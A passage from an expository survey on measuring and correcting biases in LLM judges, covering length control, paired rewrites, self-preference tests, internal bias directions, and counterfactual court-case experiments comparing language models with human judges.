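
The cheapest design leaves the answers alone and corrects the results afterwards. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Models that wrote more tended to win more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They predicted the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

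$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x.$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the model and the baseline, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer to question $x$ is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, which limits the influence of extreme differences. The last term allows for the difficulty of each question, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently. The adjusted win rate is the predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over all questions.

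Suppose that model M competes with a baseline on 100 equally difficult questions, and that length counts only as longer (+1) or shorter (−1).

| M's answer | Questions | M wins | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 80 | 48 (60%) | 0.41 |
| Shorter | 20 | 5 (25%) | −1.10 |

M's raw win rate is 53%. The regression has to satisfy $\theta + \phi = 0.41$ and $\theta - \phi = -1.10$, where $\theta$ is M's advantage in strength, so $\theta = -0.35$ and $\phi = 0.75$. With answers of equal length, M's predicted win rate is $1/(1 + e^{0.35})$, or 41%, so the adjustment turns M's lead into a deficit.

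Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling a GPT-4 model to answer briefly or at length. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the ranking of models and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

These results don't show that the correction removes only bias. As with the student essays, knowledge may be a confounder. If M's answers are longer when they are better informed, a judge that ignored length and rewarded knowledge could produce the same table, and the adjustment would remove 12 points that M earned for knowledge. Adding a useful example also makes an answer longer and better, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for it.

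### Rewriting an answer, then rewriting it back

An experiment avoids this problem by changing the length of a given answer. The auditor can delete sentences or add words that contribute no content. Deletion is easy to automate but tends to remove content, and good padding is tedious to write by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to produce the longer or shorter version.

Besides changing the length, the rewriting model may correct spelling, smooth the prose, add headings, or drop a fact. It also replaces the original author's style with its own, which matters if the judge scores that style higher. A comparison between the original and the rewritten answer therefore mixes the effect of length with the effects of these other changes.

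Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice. They designed it for reward models, the programs that score answers while another model is in training, but it works for any judge that gives scores. Write $S(a)$ for the score of answer $a$, and let $L$ and $K$ stand for "rewrite it longer" and "rewrite it shorter". If $a$ is long to begin with, the effect of length is

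$$S(L(K(a))) - S(K(a)),$$

and if it is short, the effect is $S(L(a)) - S(K(L(a)))$. The original answer's score appears in neither formula, so both texts in every comparison come from the rewriting model.

For example, suppose a long answer scores 7.0, its length accounts for 0.3 points of that, and the rewriter's polish would add 0.5. The shortened version scores $7.0 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 7.2$. Comparing it with the original would suggest that length lowers the score by 0.2 points. Rewriting the short version back to its former length gives 7.5, and the difference of 0.3 between the two rewrites is the true effect of length.

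The cancellation is exact only if a second rewrite adds no further polish and polish affects the score equally in long and short answers. RATE also doesn't separate the effect of filler from that of substance. If the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer, RATE counts their value as an effect of length, so someone still has to check the content.

### Padded and truncated answers

In a paper on remedies for bias, Soumik (2026) measured length preference using one rewrite per answer. The paper shares its short title, *Judging the Judges*, with the position study by Shi and colleagues. The tests ran from April to June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each with a base version averaging 64 words and an expansion averaging 178 words that elaborated without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie, so Soumik defined length preference as the share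 of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, a program cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, and the judge should choose the full version.

| Judge | Length preference, basic prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With combined method | Chose the complete answer, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
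| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three of the five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Claude's preference rests on a difference of only six verdicts out of 50 (28 to 22 if it declared no ties), which could easily be chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained by chance.

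In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original, so these pairs did not test padding. Soumik scored them by actual length, which counted a vote for the original as a vote for the longer answer.

Soumik takes the truncated pairs as evidence that the judges respond to more than length. The pairs can't show this for Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that looked only at length would also choose the complete answer every time. They are more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which did not reward filler but did reward completeness. Pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete would separate the two explanations for every judge, but the study had none.

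The truncated pairs do guard against a different mistake, which is to treat a judge as reliable because its verdicts never change. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, applied the same idea to 26 judges that assess answers about images. None of their nine tests alters an answer's length or author, but they include both changes that should lower the score and changes that should leave it alone. If the score goes from $y$ to $\hat{y}$ on a scale of 1 to 10, the two measures are

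$$BD = \text{average of } \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}, \qquad BC = \text{average of } 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}.$$

BD is the share of the possible drop that occurred, and BC measures stability. A judge that gave every answer a 9 would have a perfect BC of 1 and a BD of 0.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle, BD was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.1, with reasoning on. When they added a redundant description of the image to the question, BC was between 0.91 and 0.94 for all three. An auditor who measured only stability would have rated the three judges about equally, although GPT-5.1 gave nearly the same scores with or without the image.

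### What the remedies achieved

Soumik also tested ways of making judges fairer. The main ones were using a five-part scoring rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, judging the answers in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties, and combining all three. None consistently reduced the preference for length. Step-by-step reasoning increased it for four judges and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. The combined method reduced it only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

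The effects on accuracy were more favourable but depended on the judge and the data. The next table shows the judges' agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and with the known correct verdicts on 200 comparisons from LLMBar, the set of deliberately tricky pairs.

| Judge | MT-Bench, basic | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
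| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by no more than about two points. Swapping the order hurt every judge on LLMBar, because one answer in each pair is clearly better and a tie is always wrong. On MT-Bench, people declared ties in 24% of cases, while every judge except Claude did so in only 3% or 4% with the basic prompt. Some of the improvement for Flash and Llama may come from the extra ties the swap creates. This can't explain Claude's improvement, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

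For Claude, Flash and Llama, the method that brought verdicts closest to people's also increased the preference for longer answers. Perhaps people share that preference, or perhaps the longer prompts helped with something else and strengthened the length preference as a side effect. Asking people to judge the padded pairs would have distinguished these possibilities, but Soumik didn't do so.

### Checking that an edit left quality alone

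Soumik also tested formatting, which can confound length because long answers often contain more headings and lists. When the content was identical, the judges preferred a formatted version to plain prose by between 0.10 (GPT-4o) and 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on barely half the pairs, so their choices are weak evidence of what readers want. The judges' preference was also stronger for maths and factual questions than for creative writing, as one would expect if headings and lists help with technical material.

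Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated the editing. Their framework, CALM, tests judges for 12 suspected biases, including those for length, order, emotional tone, invented citations, majority opinion and the author's social identity. In most of the tests, a model edits an answer or a program adds a sentence to the instructions, and the judge decides again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge is rerun without it. The difference between the two rates is a rough estimate of the edit's effect.

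For the length test, GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer in 500 pairs about maths and science. Six judges from 2024 kept their verdicts between 88.4% (Qwen2) and 97.7% (GPT-4o) of the time, compared with 97.0% to 99.9% on a rerun. Padding therefore changed about 2 to 11 more verdicts per hundred than a rerun did. The test can't detect a bias against length, because that bias would only favour the better answer further. The answers in each pair also differed clearly in quality, and padding might change more verdicts when answers are closely matched.

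Five people with expertise in language processing checked the edits for length, emotion and logical errors, but no others. They found that all the padded answers were longer and that 92.8% had no unintended bias. The other 7.2% matter because padding changed only 2.1 extra verdicts per hundred for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and side effects in a few dozen answers could account for much of that. The logical-error edits deliberately ruin the better answer's reasoning, so a judge is correct to change its verdict in those cases.

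*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a study of seven judges and seven suspected biases, tests the effect of length more directly. A model produced two new versions of each of 4,500 answers, one with a few explanatory phrases added and one made terser. The average score given by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.84 to 6.00 for the longer versions and fell almost four times as much, to 5.24, for the shorter ones.

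Graduate students then compared 250 originals with their edited versions on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. The average for overall quality was 2.94. Xu and colleagues had set a margin of 0.30 in advance and showed that the average lay within it. This is positive evidence of equal quality, whereas finding no significant difference may only mean that the sample was small. But the study didn't report lengthened and shortened answers separately. If raters slightly preferred the longer versions and slightly disliked the shorter ones, the average would still be close to 3, and the judge's scores would partly reflect a real difference in quality.

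### Looking for bias in a judge's internal activity

Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the judge. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, at the last token before the judge wrote its score. They then compared the numbers for edited answers with those for the originals. For each kind of bias, the typical difference defines a direction, $v$.

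To test whether this direction affects scores, they changed the numbers $h$ in one layer to $h + \alpha v$ while the judge scored an unedited answer. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, this lowered scores as though the cue were present. Subtracting the direction while the judge scored an edited answer moved the score back towards its original value. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had less effect than the matching direction but more than a random one, which suggests that the biases partly overlap inside the model.

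The directions also helped predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the predictor scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the text scored 0.63.

This is good evidence about how the cues lower scores in these models. It can't show whether a reaction is a bias, because a judge that rightly marks down a missing step must also represent that step's absence somehow. The evidence for calling any of these reactions a bias is still the human ratings of quality. The researchers estimated the directions from cases in which the score moved by at least two points, so the directions describe the strongest reactions.

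### Separating self-preference from quality

An auditor can test the effect of a stated author without changing the answer. When Xu and colleagues put "GPT-2:" in front of answers, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell by 0.38 points, whereas "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. In CALM, revealing the models' names changed verdicts at most 5.7 percentage points more often than a rerun did. These tests measure the influence of a label, but a judge may also favour its own unlabelled answers, either because it recognises them or because it gives high scores to anything written in their style.

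In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often tell their own text from other text and tended to prefer their own, and that training a model to be better at recognising its own text strengthened the preference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) object in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that a model may choose its own text over another model's because its own is better.

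CALM avoids that objection by comparing the score a judge gives its own answers with the scores other judges give the same answers. Five of the six models scored themselves higher, by 3.6% to 9.4%, and ChatGPT scored itself 16.6% lower. This comparison controls for the quality of the answers but not for how generously each judge scores, so a lenient judge will seem to favour its own answers and a harsh one will seem to undervalue them. Suppose two judges, J and K, score each other's answers as well as their own.

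| | J's answers | K's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from J | 8 | 7 |
| Scores from K | 7 | 6 |

J gives its own answers 8 and K's answers 7, while K gives J's answers 7 and its own 6. Both judges rate J's answers one point higher than K's, and J scores both sets of answers one point higher than K does. Subtracting K's gap between the two sets from J's gives $(8 - 7) - (7 - 6) = 0$, so the scores show no sign of self-preference. Looking only at J's scores, or only at the two judges' scores for J's answers, would have suggested it.

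The calculation also shows why each judge under test has to assess some of its own answers. Soumik's first set of authorship pairs compared answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-4o prefers the Gemini answers, they may be better or closer to its preferences, but the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o favors its own answers. Its judgments can still serve as a reference point for the quality of the two sets. Soumik later added 100 pairs so that every family of judges had some of its own answers to assess.

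Koyama and colleagues extended the subtraction to 12 models that caption images. Each model described 4,500 images, and every model scored every caption. They first standardised each judge's average scores for the 12 authors, to remove differences in how generous the judges were and how widely they spread their scores. Then they standardised the 12 judges' scores for each author, to remove the quality on which the judges agreed. After both steps, all 12 models' scores for their own captions were above zero, both with and without human-written captions for reference.

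The highest value was 3.02 standard deviations, for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL's rating of its own captions was an extreme outlier. However, standard deviations don't show how large the preference was in points. If the other judges nearly agree on an author's score, a difference of a hundredth of a point can produce a large standardised value. Koyama and colleagues also found that some models favoured others from the same family, and that an ensemble of judges reduced both kinds of preference.

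Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality fixed directly.

1. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
3. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded $\rho$, the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times.
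4. Each model also compared equal pairs by other authors. The researchers named one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the model chose it both times, $\rho_{\text{null}}$.
5. The self-preference score is $\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at $0.741 - 0.434 = 0.307$, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at $0.193 - 0.422 = -0.229$. Eight models had clearly positive scores, nine had negative ones and three were close to zero, so by this measure self-preference is not a general property of LLM judges. When the judges had to choose a winner on each of five criteria and then take the majority, the bias shrank by 31.5% on average.

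As Yang and colleagues define $\rho_{\text{null}}$, subtracting it doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for longer answers, although they say it does. The definition counts every pair of other authors twice, once with each answer as the target, so a consistent verdict always adds one success in two. This makes $\rho_{\text{null}}$ half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself would have $\rho = 1$ and $\rho_{\text{null}} = 0.5$. Its score of 0.5 would be higher than that of any model in the study, although it chooses by length alone.

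A negative score is also ambiguous. Kimi-K2-Thinking chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10.8%. It may have preferred the other answers, or its verdicts may have depended even more on the order of the answers when one was its own. Counting how often it chose the other answer in both orders would show which.

The "equal" answers were also not exactly equal. The two scoring models' rankings had a correlation of 0.658, so the scores contain a good deal of noise. When answers by a strong and a weak model get the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the underrated one. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for pairs chosen to be difficult, but real differences in quality could still look like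 self-preference.

The largest reported self-preference, 73.3 percentage points, comes from the dictionary study by Piaget and colleagues. How to interpret this gap depends on what was compared. If a judge chose its own definitions 73.3 points more often than it chose other authors' definitions, some of the gap could reflect quality. If it chose them 73.3 points more often than the other judges did, quality would cancel out and the result would be striking. A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain any preference for the models' definitions over those in traditional dictionaries, because the models' definitions were shorter.

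### When these preferences may be legitimate

The best defence of a judge that favours longer answers is that elaboration can help a reader even when it adds no facts. Spelling out a step or restating a definition makes an explanation easier to follow, so a judge that predicts what users want should give credit for it. In Xu and colleagues' results, shortening an answer lowered its score by 0.82 points on a set of difficult science questions and by 0.39 on school arithmetic, roughly as one would expect if explanation matters more for harder material. The defence is weaker for essays, where OpRaise found that models' marks rose slightly with length but human marks didn't.

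Researchers could largely settle whether judges are right to prefer padded explanations by giving them to some people and the originals to others, then testing what each group understood. If the padded versions helped people understand, the judges were right to prefer them. If readers took longer and learned no more, the purpose of the explanations would give no reason to prefer the padded versions. A judge that chose a long, incomplete answer over a short, complete one would be wrong whether or not padding helps readers.

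Self-preference has a similar defence. When a model writes the best answer it can, it applies the same standard it uses to judge answers, so its own answers tend to score well. A professor may likewise give an anonymous essay a high mark because it argues the way the professor would, and not out of vanity. The preference is sound if the standard is sound, so the auditor's main question is whether the model's standard matches that of the people who rely on its verdicts.

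Questions with checkable answers can be used to test whether a judge favors its own work. A judge will probably approve its own wrong answers too often, because whatever led to the mistake also affects its judging. Its approval rate should therefore be compared with its rate for another model's answers that contain the same mistakes. If the rates are equal, the judge is repeating its mistake rather than favoring its own work. If it approves its own answers more often, a third model can rewrite both sets in one style. A preference that disappears after the rewriting came from style or recognition. If the preference persists, it must come from a remaining difference in content, which a human expert can then assess.

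## Court cases with legally irrelevant facts changed

The law limits which facts may count in a court case, so irrelevant influences are often easier to identify there than in answer grading, where nobody has settled how much credit length deserves. For example, a defendant's charm doesn't affect what a statute means. Researchers can therefore make counterfactual pairs from one case file by changing a legally irrelevant fact. They have done this with both real judges and language models, so the results can be compared.

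### A war crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge worked alone and had an hour. The file closely followed the real case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's highest-ranking officer, whose support had helped Bosnian Serb forces attack Muslim civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting. On appeal, the legal question was whether this offence requires "specific direction", meaning that the accused aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the army that committed them.

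The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision which held that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours affirming the conviction. The others received a decision that required specific direction, which favours reversal. The defendant was either "Ante Horvat", who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or "Borislav Vuković", who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge saw one of the four combinations in this 2 × 2 design.

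Spamann and Klöhn decided who got which version of the case, which avoided the confounders that would affect a study of court records and that make the parole study hard to interpret. In court records, remorseful defendants may have committed lesser crimes or had better lawyers, and cases with a helpful precedent may differ from the rest. Most disputes also end without a published opinion, so those with one are an unusual sample. Crossing the factors also shows which is stronger, because the precedent and the defendant's character favor opposite outcomes in two of the versions.

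The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant.

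### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7. They ran each of the four versions of the case with the same 25 seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. Most of the rates are calculated from the differences between groups and the regression estimates they report.

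| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent favoured affirming and 76% of the time when it favoured reversal, a statistically significant difference. It affirmed slightly more often for the sympathetic defendant (90%) than for the unsympathetic one (84%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. It resembled the students in both respects.

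The comparison uses few human judges, who appear from their rates to have been in groups of 10, 7, 6 and 8. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the data because three judges had chosen to reverse while giving reasons for affirming. In the corrected data, the gap between the two defendants' affirmance rates is 37 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the 17 judges whose precedent favoured affirming. Four of the ten who had Horvat's case affirmed, compared with all seven who had Vuković's. The judges were also more likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, which fits no theory of judging and probably reflects the small numbers.

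### Why it matters that the precedent moved the model

The same 100 runs that showed no effect of sympathy did show an effect of precedent. This rules out the possibility that sympathy had no effect because the model affirmed every conviction or could not follow the file. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, make the related point that, for human judges, measuring the effects of non-legal factors is no substitute for measuring the effect of law, since either could be responsible for the remaining variation.

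GPT-4o passes this check only narrowly, since it still affirmed about three times in four when the precedent favoured reversal. This was not an error, because the precedents were persuasive, not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts affirm most convictions. Such a lean would make a mild effect of sympathy hard to detect. Where the precedent favoured affirming, the case was far from close for GPT-4o. Where it favoured reversal, the verdicts were less certain, but with 25 runs per version, the 95% interval for the difference between the defendants extends to about 16 percentage points in Horvat's favour.

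Posner and Saran ran 14 more replications, using GPT-4o at two other temperatures and six newer models at two temperatures each. The precedent moved verdicts in the right direction in 13 runs and in the wrong direction in one, GPT-4.1 at the lower temperature. The models' affirmance rates were closer to the students' than to the judges' in every run except the two with GPT-4.1. Sympathy had the expected effect on Llama 4 Scout at both temperatures and on GPT-4.1 at one, the reverse effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro at one, and no significant effect in the other ten runs.

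The stronger models were only loosely "closer to students." Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by 58 to 60. Always following the precedent would produce differences of about 35 points from the students and 58 from the judges, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time, and was much stricter about it than the students.

### Doubts about the replication

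The trial judgments averaged 229,000 tokens and the precedents 54,000, but GPT-4o could take in only 128,000, so Posner and Saran had it summarise these documents first. They suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant, which would explain why some models that read the full file reacted to him when GPT-4o did not. But they describe those cues as appearing only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full. If anything, summarising the rest should have made the cues more prominent. The summaries are a bigger concern for the precedent, because losing a nuance there could have weakened its effect.

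When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same 25 seeds, 76 of the 100 verdicts were the same. Independent runs at the rates in the table would agree about 80% of the time, so fixing the seeds seems to have made no difference, and the runs amount to reruns of one judge rather than verdicts from 25 judges. Posner and Saran accept this, and say that their significance tests describe the stability of a single model.

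"Sympathy" also covers several differences at once. Horvat is a Croat and Vuković a Serb, and the two men differ in remorse and in what they did after the war. If GPT-4o had treated them differently, the experiment could not have shown which difference was responsible.

Remorse might be legally relevant, because a judge could take it as a sign that the defendant never intended the crimes. Posner and Saran mention this possibility but found no judge or model that gave this reason. The judges' verdicts also count against this explanation. Evidence of what Horvat intended should matter most under the precedent that requires him to have aimed his help at the crimes, yet under that precedent the judges treated the two men almost alike.

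Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, sympathy had no effect on its decisions, and precedent no longer had one. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, sympathy had a significant effect, which they describe as bringing the model closer to human judges. But the effect was in the wrong direction, because GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

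### GPT-5 and a car accident

A war crimes appeal is not typical work for a judge, so the follow-up used an ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Each judge had 50 minutes. In the case, a passenger with severe injuries sues the friend who was driving. A court has already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, or Kansas law, which at the time capped such damages at $250,000.

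The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. If the judge sits in Wyoming, a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. If the judge sits in South Dakota, a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. The third factor was whether the file made the passenger or the driver more likeable, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer. With two settings for each of the three factors, there were eight versions of the case.

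Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times. It chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 52% of the human judges did. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the likeable party, so even the judges did not show the sympathy effect from the war crimes experiment.

The comparison makes the judges look worse than they were. Only 13 judges worked under the Wyoming rule, and ten of them (77%) applied it correctly. The other 48 had the South Dakota standard, and 22 of them (46%) gave the expected answer. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota law has only one correct answer here, since the standard lists several connections to weigh and the case materials permit exceptions. Some judges did make a mistake, however. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 argued that the two people lived in different states,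 overlooking that the relevant residence is the one at the time of the accident.

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of these models showed a sympathy effect. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. An auditor who had varied only how likeable the parties were would have given it a perfect score.

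### Is it good for a judge to follow the rules?

Legal formalism holds that judges should apply the rules whatever the result. Legal realists argue that judges do depart from rules for moral or practical reasons, and many think they sometimes should. Posner and Saran take the realist view seriously. If such departures keep the law tolerable and help it develop, a model with a perfect score could endanger the rule of law. They point out that the models decided the war crimes appeal much as students did. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

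This argument doesn't show that judges are right wherever they differ from students, because there are many other reasons to prefer an experienced judge, such as skill in handling witnesses and weighing disputed facts. Students may well be better at applying a precedent, since that is most of what they have practised. Realists also don't usually defend departures like the judges' in the war crimes case, which depended on a man's conduct after the war rather than the justice of the legal rule. No judge was willing to give that reason in writing.

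The damages cap is a better example for realists. In the accident case, 69% of judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, although it was the expected answer for only 54% of them. The sample is too small to establish an aversion to the cap, but the idea is plausible. A judge who reads about a disfigured woman may think it unjust to withhold two thirds of her compensation. Both judges who avoided the cap under the Wyoming rule said so when they invoked a public policy exception. A formalist would answer that the legislature chose the cap, and that her compensation should not depend on which judge she gets.

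A stronger realist argument concerns one model deciding many cases. Human judges hold different philosophies, and their disagreements expose weak rules and give higher courts something to resolve. A model that gives the same answer 200 times out of 200 produces no such disagreement, which would be a loss even if every answer were correct. Posner wants a person to decide the close calls for a similar reason, so that others can argue about the decision.

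An auditor has to take a side on whether some facts are legally irrelevant. Formalists and realists may agree that a judge should make the same choice of law for a paramedic as for a drug dealer, but disagree about whether the harshness of a damages cap is legally irrelevant to that choice.

### Changing the order of the evidence

The order in which a judge reads the evidence is a less controversial example. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested its effect using simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had a statement of the charges, a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the two parts in either order and rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In roughly half of the trials, the model also gave an interim rating after the first part. Each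 model completed 720 trials with the basic instructions, each in a separate conversation. The human ratings for comparison came from an earlier experiment with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

| | Interim rating | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
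| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Whatever came last had more influence on people and on both models. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or the human sample. Because each trial used a randomly chosen case, a difference as small as 0.23 could partly reflect which cases came up, but across both procedures the effect of order on GPT-5.2 remained highly significant after adjusting for the case. Randomness in sampling the output did not explain the effect either, since average ratings at a temperature of 0.2 had correlations of 0.99 or more with those at 1.

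In people, giving an interim rating strengthened the influence of the evidence that came next. GPT-4o's ratings instead moved toward guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.27 when the evidence of guilt did. GPT-5.2's ratings moved toward guilt only when the evidence of guilt came last. An organisation that asks a model for a preliminary view before the full file is ready may therefore change its final view.

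Bessis and colleagues tried three other prompts, which told the model to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. With GPT-4o, the prompt to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points, about a fifth. With GPT-5.2, the prompt to be ready to justify the rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The effect persisted under every prompt. The researchers left out prompts that ask for written step-by-step reasoning because these could themselves have introduced an interim judgment.

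Probability theory gives a reason to call this an error. If $A$ and $B$ are two pieces of evidence, then $P(A)P(B \mid A) = P(B)P(A \mid B)$, so a reasoner who updates correctly reaches the same conclusion in either order. The order in this experiment was random and carried no information about guilt, so it did not justify giving the ending more weight, as readers may reasonably do in general because writers often put their conclusion last.

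### Sixty-five labels in Chinese criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, varied far more factors. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 labels, such as the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each label they found the sentence that stated it and substituted alternatives, which produced 177,100 versions of case facts. They removed some cases in which a label would be legally relevant, such as bribery cases when testing the defendant's occupation. Sixteen models, mostly small or medium-sized ones without step-by-step reasoning, then set prison terms.

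Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of documents for which the model's output changes when a label changes:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, p_l}{\sum_l w_l}.$$

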